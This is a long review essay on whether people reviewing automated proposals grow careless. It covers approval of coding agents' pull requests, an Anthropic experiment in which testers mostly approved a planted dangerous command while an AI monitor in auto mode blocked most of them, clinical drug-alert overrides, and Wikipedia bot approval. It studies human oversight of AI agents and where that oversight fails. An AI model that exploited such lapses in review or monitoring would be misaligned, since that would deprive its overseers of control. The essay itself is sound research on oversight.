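Reviewers who always approve 60% of sound pull requests and 10% of faulty ones would still see their overall approval rate rise from 27.9% to 42.4% if the share of sound pull requests rose from about 36% to about 65%. That would be a large improvement in a few months, but coding agents were improving quickly in 2025, and the four that account for nearly all of these reviews were updated that year.

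In one of several checks on this explanation, Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of the agents' pull requests did not fall, so reviewers were not simply approving smaller changes. The pull requests could still have improved without getting shorter.

They also tested whether approval followed a reviewer's experience or the calendar date, as it would if better models were the cause. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This is the strongest evidence that something about the reviewers changed, but experience and the date rise together for each reviewer, so they are hard to separate when a reviewer has done only 17 reviews.

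Experience could also have improved the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied the same collection and found that people who took part in reviewing agents' work were often steering the agent, such as by telling it what to do next. Someone who does this for months may learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. They would then approve more pull requests because the pull requests had improved, and that improvement would track their experience rather than the date.

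Agents could have produced better work even though approval of human-written code fell. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time when an agent had written the code and 37.8% when a person had. By June, the rate for human-written code in the same projects had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agent-written code was about ten points higher. If developers had started giving their easier tasks to agents, the work left for people would have been harder to approve. Both rates would then have changed in this way even if reviewers were as attentive as before.

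Reviewers may also have started out too suspicious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones. If reviewers rejected some good edits early on, part of the later rise in approval was a correction. The survey relied on self-reports, not observed reviews, so it can't show how large that part was.

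Duma and colleagues found that most of the agents' pull requests received no review. The approval rate therefore covers only the ones somebody chose to review, and it will change if people start choosing different ones.

Other evidence suggests that people do not generally approve AI-written code without careful review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer attention or worse code, and an average across reviewers can't show whether each one became less careful over time.

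There is fairly good evidence that people approve more of an agent's code as they gain experience with it, but much weaker evidence that they catch fewer of its errors. A count of the defects found after approval would help settle the question, but the public data do not include one.

### One dangerous command

An experiment can avoid this problem, because the researchers know which item is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

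A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

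Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of habituation among reviewers of AI agents, because each tester worked alone and had no team backlog to clear. Tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The two groups would still be comparable if the vendor had chosen at random how many prompts each tester answered first, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when to show the command. If the vendor showed it after a fixed time, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts by then, so the group with 50 or more prompts would contain more people who had been careless from the start.

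The decline also explains little of the overall result. If all the testers had caught the command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. So most of the failure was present before the session's prompts had much chance to tire the testers.

The setting probably accounts for some of those misses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Others may not have understood the command, or may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers would catch on their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% may apply better to developers' own work,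 since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment while announcing that Claude Code would start most users in *auto mode*, where a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. A low human catch rate supports this change, which also lets the company's agents work longer without interruption. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu told him before the company published these figures that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

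The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic had reported how often the testers and the model refused safe commands in the same sessions, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every unsafe command.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex but examine plans.

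The rejection rates alone don't establish this. Anthropic expects most prompts to be for safe, routine commands, which leaves little to reject. Plans give people more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because it contains a mistake, because they prefer another approach, or because they have just thought of something to add.

The rejection rate for permission prompts has fallen since March, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of them, which implies they rejected about 7%. The fall looks like habituation across the whole user base, but the model has also changed since then, and so has the set of prompts people see, partly because many users have set standing rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt.

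Still, there are good reasons to expect people to read plans more carefully than prompts. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, when they are already thinking about what to do. Prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day, by Anthropic's account, and each may show a line of code whose effect depends on what came before it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey asked about seven types of action, and often approving just one of them this way was enough to be counted in the 61%. Still, the result suggests that people who review code carefully can be careless about approval prompts.

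Concern about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. In the same survey, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets such as passwords, and 62% about unsafe commands. Developers in safety-critical settings reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. They may use agents more and so face more prompts, and the figures are self-reported. Still, warnings about the risks are unlikely to help much if people who already worry about them approve just as readily.

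Even with a 39% rejection rate, users may let the agent settle most of the choices inside a plan. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers randomly chose which of two options the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it only about half the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because such questions often have more than one reasonable answer.

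An editor who approves birth years one at a time is much like someone answering permission prompts. The library could instead ask the editor to approve a plan, such as updating birth years from a newly digitised set of obituaries. The editor might then notice that the plan has no step for telling apart writers who share a name, an omission that is hard to see when reviewing a single change from 1871 to 1877. But if the plan included that step and the model got it wrong for one novelist, approving the plan would not catch the error.

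### Overload across a team

The clearest case of overload comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. Merging a pull request adds it to the main version of the code.

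By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had about doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

People were reviewing more in total, although these percentages make it look as if they were reviewing less. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. Applying the percentages to those totals gives roughly the following numbers.

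| What happened to the pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each person commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved nearly twice as many without commenting. The monthly figures followed the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

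One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for detailed feedback and had to spread it over more code. If habituation were the main cause, the number of commented reviews per person should have fallen too. Habituation may still have contributed, since the reviewers were also gaining experience with AI-written code, and the study did not test how each reviewer responded to successive pull requests. Reviewers can also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

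Scrutiny fell across the whole review queue, and reviewers did not seem to single out AI-written code for lighter treatment. After the target came in, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, once He and colleagues adjusted for size. These pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision.

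Part of the fall in human review was also due to company policy rather than reviewers paying less attention. The company brought in AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically.

He and colleagues could also check what happened after approval, which Yu and colleagues could not. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and AI-authored changes did not seem to receive extra bug fixes in the two weeks after they were merged. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But the lost human review may still have been useful, since the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. Problems also lead to reverts only if somebody notices them, and fewer people were reading the code.

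The company was unusually committed to AI and put no limit on its developers' use of it, so other teams may feel the strain later or less severely. But people who aren't programmers face the problem too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have built tools to keep track of the agents, because even someone who never lost concentration would have to leave much of the output unread or give up a large part of their other work.

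## What do overridden clinical alerts show about volume?

Hospitals have asked clinicians to respond to computer prompts for more than two decades, and researchers have often used patients' records to judge whether the responses were right. Most of the code-review studies lacked that check, so clinical alerts can show more about how volume affects people's decisions.

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known risks. If it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys, it displays an alert, usually in a window that interrupts the order. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and continue, often after picking a reason from a list. The match can be loose. *Identifying false-positive drug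 allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes an Alabama hospital where an order for codeine sets off an alert if the patient's record lists an allergy to morphine, because the two drugs belong to the same class.

Overriding an alert means rejecting the machine's advice, while approving a proposed edit means accepting it. A clinician who dismisses every alert is not showing automation bias and may trust the machine too little. But both actions can become habits, because one click lets the work continue while the alternative requires stopping to think or finding another option. Override studies are therefore useful evidence about habituation and overload, but they provide little evidence about how readily people believe what a machine proposes.

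### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across those studies, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and expert reviewers later judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

How often reviewers approved of overrides depends heavily on the type of alert. In the individual study results that Poly and colleagues list, reviewers approved of at least 83% of allergy-alert overrides. The range was 0% to 84% for drug interactions and 12% to 87.5% for kidney-related alerts. Some of this spread comes from the research methods. Each team wrote its own criteria, and the 0% comes from a study of intensive-care overrides in which clinicians had called the warning inaccurate. In another intensive-care study from about the same time, the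 figure for drug interactions was 82%.

The reviewers' judgements seem to track real danger. In the second study, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may have widened the gap if the reviewers could see what later happened to the patient, but it probably doesn't explain all of a sixfold difference.

### When ignoring most alerts is reasonable

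A 90% override rate may be a sensible response to mostly irrelevant alerts rather than a sign of negligence. Missing a dangerous prescription is worse than showing an unnecessary alert, so hospitals tend to set their software to issue many alerts. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (2026) describes this as a signal detection problem, in which catching more real dangers usually means raising more false alarms.

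The records behind the alerts are also poor. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) found that 38.2% of the reactions in opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals were side effects, such as an upset stomach, rather than immune reactions. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (2025), 30% to 50% of stored allergy labels lack details a clinician needs to judge the risk.

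Even alerts labelled as severe can be unhelpful. At one teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Combinations of two types of blood thinner accounted for half of the alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

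In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged whether the alert and the physician's response were each appropriate in 382 cases from an emergency department in Seoul.

| Alert | Physician followed it | Physician overrode it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Not relevant (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Park and colleagues rated 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate. A physician who overrode all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 354 times, or 92.7%. When nearly all alerts are irrelevant, overall accuracy is as uninformative as the approval rate is when nearly all proposals are right.

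The rows of the table are more useful than the 93% override rate, which doesn't separate relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. Physicians followed 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones, so their decisions did depend on whether an alert was relevant. But they also dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts.

These numbers are rough because Park and colleagues drew their cases from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, agreement among the reviewers was only fair to moderate, and the definition of a relevant alert included whether it had helped the physician. They also found a problem with the hospital's log, which recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted even though, in at least 155 of those cases, the physician ordered the same drug for the same patient again within 48 hours.

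Physicians at the Alabama hospital seemed to distinguish much less between alerts. In 2023 they overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts. The rate was 98.7% when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy and 99.0% when it only belonged to the same class. It was 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for the others. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate an alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

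This looks a lot like rubber-stamping, but the researchers did not check whether individual overrides were right. Some may have been, because 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received. A physician who knows that a patient took codeine last month without trouble has a good reason to override even an exact match.

### Overload or desensitisation?

Researchers often blame overrides on *alert fatigue*, a decline in clinicians' response to alerts when they see too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that the term covers two ideas. Under *cognitive overload*, clinicians get more information than they have time to sort, so they miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. Under *desensitisation*, or habituation, they respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly.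 Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts or simpler work, while desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas with records covering 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

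The reminders resemble proposed edits more closely than the drug alerts do, because a clinician who accepts a reminder is going along with the machine's suggestion. They are also more informative statistically. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the acceptance rate for drug alerts had little room to fall.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Those who received more reminders per visit than the median clinician accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of repeats was five percentage points higher.

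If each additional reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, the number of reminders clinicians act on per visit may hardly change at first. Suppose they accept 25% of reminders when a visit brings two. They would accept 17.5% at three and about 12% at four, which works out to 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49 accepted reminders per visit. With five reminders, the number would drop to 0.43. This is what one would expect if a visit has room for a limited amount of extra care, whatever the software suggests. The pattern also resembles the one at the software company, where reviewers went on commenting on about three pull requests a month while the total grew.

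That calculation assumes that extra reminders lower acceptance, but low acceptance could also lead to extra reminders. If a reminder reappears until somebody acts on it, clinicians who dismiss reminders will receive more of them, and more repeats, than colleagues who accept them at once. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not experimentally vary the number of reminders, so their data cannot rule this out.

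The study found no link between alert acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This is weak evidence against overload from workload, because an annual total doesn't distinguish a rushed clinician from one who works more days.

A test of desensitisation tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six newly introduced reminders, each followed for at least six months. If repeated exposure desensitised clinicians, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed this pattern, and its decline probably had more to do with patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

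Ancker and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support desensitisation. But that evidence came from only six new reminders, and the median clinician already got more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may have become used to the reminder window long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The response to a particular alert can therefore decline over time, even if this does not happen with every alert.

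Overrides have risen over longer periods. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review by Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), cites a study of two large academic medical centres where clinicians overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share of alerts they accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Habituation could explain this, but so could worse alerts, if patients' allergy lists grew longer without becoming more accurate. Many of the clinicians would also have changed over nine years, so the trend does not show that any one person became less responsive.

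### Fewer and more specific alerts

Alerts can be useful even when people override most of them. If too many poor alerts cause the problem, removing them is the obvious remedy, but it can also remove some of this benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. They did so in 50 of the 56 studies without random assignment but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, so the overall figure is probably too favourable. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients.

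Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts, because the patient has had the drug before and presumably tolerated it. But physicians accepted only 1,074 of the year's allergy alerts, and 718 of those were for drugs the patient had already received. The broader version of the rule, which would hide all such alerts, would have removed two thirds of the warnings that changed an order. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, but somebody would need to check before switching the alerts off. The remaining alerts would not be much more persuasive either, since physicians overrode 98.8% of them.

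Better evidence about volume comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the change with the six months after. The change replaced a short list of important interactions, chosen by the hospital's experts, with a much larger commercial list. Interruptions about drug interactions rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11, and the share that clinicians accepted fell from 30.7% to 6.2%.

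Multiplying these figures gives about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders before the change and 0.7 after it. Clinicians changed about as many orders as before, even though they saw more than five times as many interruptions.

In March 2016 the hospital halved interruptions from interaction alerts by no longer automatically showing the least severe ones. Acceptance then rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle group. Wright and colleagues looked at each group separately, so the gain cannot have come simply from dropping alerts that people always dismissed. The gain was still small compared with the earlier collapse.

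However, the total number of alerts fell by less than this suggests, from about 35 per 100 orders to about 28, because clinicians also received alerts about doses, allergies and duplicate drugs. Cutting all alerts by half might have helped more. Wright and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may have already stopped trusting the system, in which case removing bad alerts would not quickly restore their trust.

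The researchers think that how the new system presented its alerts mattered more than how many there were. The old system showed an alert as soon as the doctor selected a drug. The new one showed all the alerts together when the doctor came to sign the orders, after most of the work was done. The doctor could then override them all with one click, without giving a reason. Alerts about taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, a blood thinner, give a fairly clean comparison. Their number fell from 419 to 341, but the share that doctors accepted also fell, from 31.7% to 17.9%.

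### Ranking alerts by severity

The old Boston system also varied its alerts by severity. It blocked the most severe combinations altogether, asked for a reason before allowing moderate ones, and displayed the mildest as a line of text without interrupting the order. In the new system every alert interrupted the order, and only its colour, icon and label showed how serious it was.

Advocates of ranking alerts by severity often cite a comparison by Paterno and colleagues. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians in that comparison accepted the most severe alerts 100% of the time where the system ranked alerts, and 34% of the time where it did not. But a 100% rate suggests that the software left clinicians no choice. That was true in Boston, where acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4% after the hospital changed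 systems. These figures therefore don't show that labeling an alert as severe makes clinicians read it more carefully.

The moderate alerts are a fairer test, because clinicians could override them in both Boston systems. Acceptance of these alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Losing the ranking may have contributed, but so may the extra alerts, the later timing and the single click.

Ranking also requires people to agree on what is severe. Wright and colleagues note that commercial databases differ even in which interactions they include. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026), which compares three such databases, still calls for a common scale. Hospitals have other reasons to leave weak alerts on. Masud and colleagues mention fear of lawsuits if a hospital disables a warning that might have helped someone, and commercial software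 that offers few ways to filter alerts.

### Blocking the order

A *hard stop* prevents a clinician from completing an order until the problem is resolved. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested one with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. They wanted to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin.

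According to Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), the software refused the second drug for half of the clinicians. They could get round the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. A pharmacist phoned the other half to warn them, as was already the hospital's practice.

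A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 similar orders in the other group. No other remedy discussed here had nearly as large an effect. This measure may somewhat overstate the benefit of hard stops, since a clinician who gave up on the computer and phoned the pharmacy would also have counted as a success. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

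The hospitals stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients it affected. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four seems to have been harmed as a result, but the researchers did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so the trial does not show whether it did more good than harm overall. The ethics board had at first doubted that it was right to withhold the alert from the comparison group, but it ended up withdrawing the alert from everyone.

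Strom concluded that hospitals should reserve hard stops for cases with no acceptable exception. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. By contrast, some patients in the trial needed the drug combination that the software blocked.

### What carries over to approving edits

Getting more reminders made clinicians less likely to accept them, but in most approval queues the quick click accepts the suggestion. A library that doubles its editors' queue should therefore expect more approvals. If proposals that nobody had time to read stayed in the queue, overload would instead produce a backlog, which is easier to notice than careless approvals.

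Hospitals are usually advised to make alerts more accurate, because clinicians learn to dismiss alerts when most of them are wrong. This advice does not carry over so easily to editors, who learn to approve proposals because most are right and would have even less reason to pay attention if the proposals improved. The advice to cut uninformative prompts does transfer. If an editor has to approve 50 changes to punctuation for every change to a birth year, a quick approval will be right nearly every time, and the editor will have had little practice at anything else when a wrong birth year arrives. Taking the punctuation changes out of the queue would help, provided that someone has checked that they are safe, which is part of the wider problem of routing edits by risk.

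Repeated prompts may do more damage in an approval queue than in a clinic. A clinician who has good reason to dismiss a reminder loses a few seconds each time it returns. An editor who rejects 1877 as the novelist's birth year may see the model propose it again next month, because the misleading obituary is still there. If the editor has an independent 80% chance of catching the error each time, the chance that it gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The software should therefore record rejections and repeat a proposal only when new evidence appears.

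At the Boston hospital, a single click could override a whole batch of alerts, which removed any need to look at them one by one. A button that approves every proposal on the page removes the same need. Wright and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the single click from that of the other changes.

The hard-stop trial suggests that making a risky action harder can change behaviour far more than adding another warning. A library, for example, could require a second editor's agreement before a birth year is changed. But in a drug database, the same rule could keep a wrong dose in use while the correction waits for approval.

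## How do wikis govern edits made by bots?

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia approve a *bot*, a program that edits pages automatically, together with the task it will do. The bot's individual edits then take effect without further approval. Wikipedia's bot policy normally limits a bot to 20 edits a minute, or 1,200 an hour. An editor who spent 30 seconds on each edit would need ten hours to check one hour of edits made at that rate.

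Approving a bot's task works best when all the edits are alike. Dalgali and Crowston, in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, give the example of PkbwcgsBot 20, which repairs some broken links to the Wall Street Journal. Someone who understands how the bot does this, and has seen it repair 50 links correctly, can be fairly confident about the next one. Fifty correct birth years taken from obituaries would be less reassuring, because the next obituary might be about a different person with the same name.

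The policy therefore generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. Even correcting spelling depends on context, since a misspelled word may be part of a quotation. It allows exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no wrong changes, or if the community accepts a certain rate of them, as it does for bots that revert vandalism.

### From request to approval

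The person who will run the bot, its operator, files a public request. The operator must state precisely what the bot will do and link to any discussions showing that other editors want the task done. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers experienced in running bots, then discusses the request with anyone else who wants to comment.

Some requests fail at this stage. DiyarBot's operator asked to make repetitive edits that would be tedious by hand. That description fits nearly every bot, and a member of the group rejected the request as far too vague. PkbwcgsBot 10 would have fixed redirects that lead to other redirects, but two members agreed within an afternoon that established bots already did this well.

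If a request looks sound, a member of the group usually approves a short trial. The bot makes a limited number of real edits, slowly enough for people to inspect them, and the operator has to review the edits and repair any mistakes. The group approved DannyS712 bot 33 after a trial of 52 edits in 2019. Its operator reported doing the first few by hand to perfect the bot's search pattern, then previewing the rest and seeing no errors.

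This trial tested the bot with its operator watching, so it is weaker evidence of how the bot would do alone. Even an unsupervised trial of 52 edits can easily miss rare errors, since a bot that gets 1% of its edits wrong has a 59% chance of making that many without a mistake. Other people can inspect the trial edits, but the policy makes the operator responsible for doing so. If nobody else checks them, the group is relying on the word of the person seeking approval.

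Approval covers only the task in the request. The operator can fix bugs and make small improvements without a new request, but a completely new task usually needs one. The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially when it trusts the operator.

### Correction after approval

Once a bot is running, Wikipedia relies on people to notice its mistakes. Each edit appears in the page's public history, and other editors can revert it. Many bots have a stop button that others can use. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, and anyone can ask for the bot to be re-examined, after which it may lose its approval. The operator has to repair the damage, which is often easier than fixing a careless person's mistakes because the bot's edits follow one rule and are listed under one account.

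Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from its list of recent changes by default. This saves editors from scrolling past thousands of routine edits, but fewer people are likely to see a bot's error than the same error by a person. A bot that makes 20 edits a minute and gets 1% of them wrong adds 12 errors an hour until someone notices.

HagermanBot, which signed comments on discussion pages when their writers forgot to, shows how a bot can go wrong after approval. The group approved it on 2 December 2006, less than 40 hours after discussion of the request began. The bot then had trouble identifying which comments needed a signature, and its operator fixed this.

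More complaints came when the bot was working as intended. One editor preferred to type a username instead of using the standard code, and the bot kept adding a second signature. Another disliked a bot changing people's messages without their consent, and a third objected that its edits hid vandalism from editors watching the page. Others were angry that it signed for them before they could do it themselves. The operator had to change the bot again.

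According to Dalgali and Crowston, nobody had raised these potential harms in the approval discussion. A longer trial might have exposed the technical fault, but checking the edits for errors would not have revealed most of the later complaints, because the bot was doing what its request described. To anticipate those complaints, someone would have had to ask the people whose comments the bot would sign.

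### When a person confirms each edit

Wikipedia also has *semi-automated editing*, in which a tool prepares a change and a person decides whether to save it. The best-known tool, AutoWikiBrowser, goes through an editor's list of pages and loads each one with suggested changes already made. *General fixes* lists some of the small repairs it can suggest, such as converting curly quotation marks to straight ones or removing duplicated fields from a citation.

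Like the changes in the library's queue, these suggestions are proposals that a person can easily approve without reading. Wikipedia's main safeguard is to hold whoever saves a change responsible for it, even if a tool suggested the edit.

The bot policy also covers *bot-like editing*. Editors have to stop or may be blocked if they make edits at high speed or on a large scale that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive human would not make. This applies whether the edits are made by a bot, by a person using a script, or entirely by hand. Editing quickly is not an offence in itself, especially for a short time.

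In effect, Wikipedia doesn't treat a click to approve an edit as evidence that someone reviewed it. This is practical, because other editors can see the errors in an edit but not how carefully someone read it before approving it.

But the rule misses errors that an attentive person could also make. If an editor used a tool to approve hundreds of birth years and a few came from obituaries of the wrong people, each mistake might look like an honest one. The rule also applies only after someone has noticed a problem.

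### The Magioladitis case

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that settles serious disputes between editors, applied this rule in 2017. The dispute concerned Magioladitis, an administrator who ran a bot called Yobot and had been a member of the Bot Approvals Group. Many of the disputed edits were *cosmetic*, meaning they changed a page's underlying code but nothing a reader would see.

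Magioladitis argued that the edits were beneficial and that the conflict had not affected readers. Even if so, the edits took up other editors' time. The bot policy restricts cosmetic changes partly because they fill page histories and watchlists (lists of pages that editors follow) with edits not worth reviewing. Someone who has to look past many harmless changes may miss a harmful one, as can happen with clinical alerts.

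The first case ended in March 2017. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee recounts in *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2* (2017) that it barred Magioladitis from most semi-automated edits that did not change how a page looked. It also warned him that if someone stopped his bot, he could not continue its edits from his own account in a way that might evade the block. Without such a rule, anyone whose bot failed to get approval could make the same edits by clicking through them.

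The editor who requested the second case said that Magioladitis had since made high-speed, bot-like edits from his main account while a task for Yobot was still awaiting approval. The committee voted 13 to 0 for the principle that it didn't matter whether a bot or a person had made such edits. It also held that an editor who makes many similar edits quickly must stop and discuss them when others raise concerns, regardless of the number of edits per minute.

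The committee then banned him indefinitely from using AutoWikiBrowser and similar tools, which asked him to confirm each edit. It let his bots, which edited without asking him, continue with tasks that others had examined and approved. The ban also reflected a long record of disputes, so it doesn't show that the committee thought approving tasks was safer for everyone. Still, the committee evidently did not think that his confirmation of each edit was enough of a safeguard.

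An earlier case shows how hard such rules are to enforce. In 2012 the committee banned Rich Farmbrough, one of Wikipedia's most active editors, from using automation. Lord Roem (2012), in *R&I review closed, Rich Farmbrough near closure*, reported that the committee would presume an edit was automated if it reasonably appeared to be. One arbitrator thought this was still unenforceable, because Farmbrough had used automation before without disclosing it. A later amendment required him to press the edit button and type each change himself, according to The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Some editors thought the penalty was too harsh for a dispute mostly about minor edits.

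### Could the approvals group become a rubber stamp?

The approvals group makes far fewer decisions than someone reviewing individual edits, and it makes them in public, where others can object. It should therefore suffer less from habituation and overload. But a careless approval does more damage, because it can let through thousands of bad edits instead of one.

Dalgali and Crowston studied the discussions of 100 bot requests to see what distinguished the successful ones. Discussions of approved bots lasted about 21 days on average, compared with about 12 days for the rest. They suggest that the group was trading speed for better decisions. A simpler explanation is that an approved bot usually has to complete a trial and wait for people to discuss the results, while the group can reject a vague or redundant request at once. Elapsed time also doesn't show how long anyone spent examining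 the bot.

They also looked for common words and phrases. Phrases about usefulness, such as "looks good", were common in discussions of approved bots. They found none about harmlessness, even though the policy requires bots to be harmless. They conclude that requests and discussions should explicitly cover potential harms.

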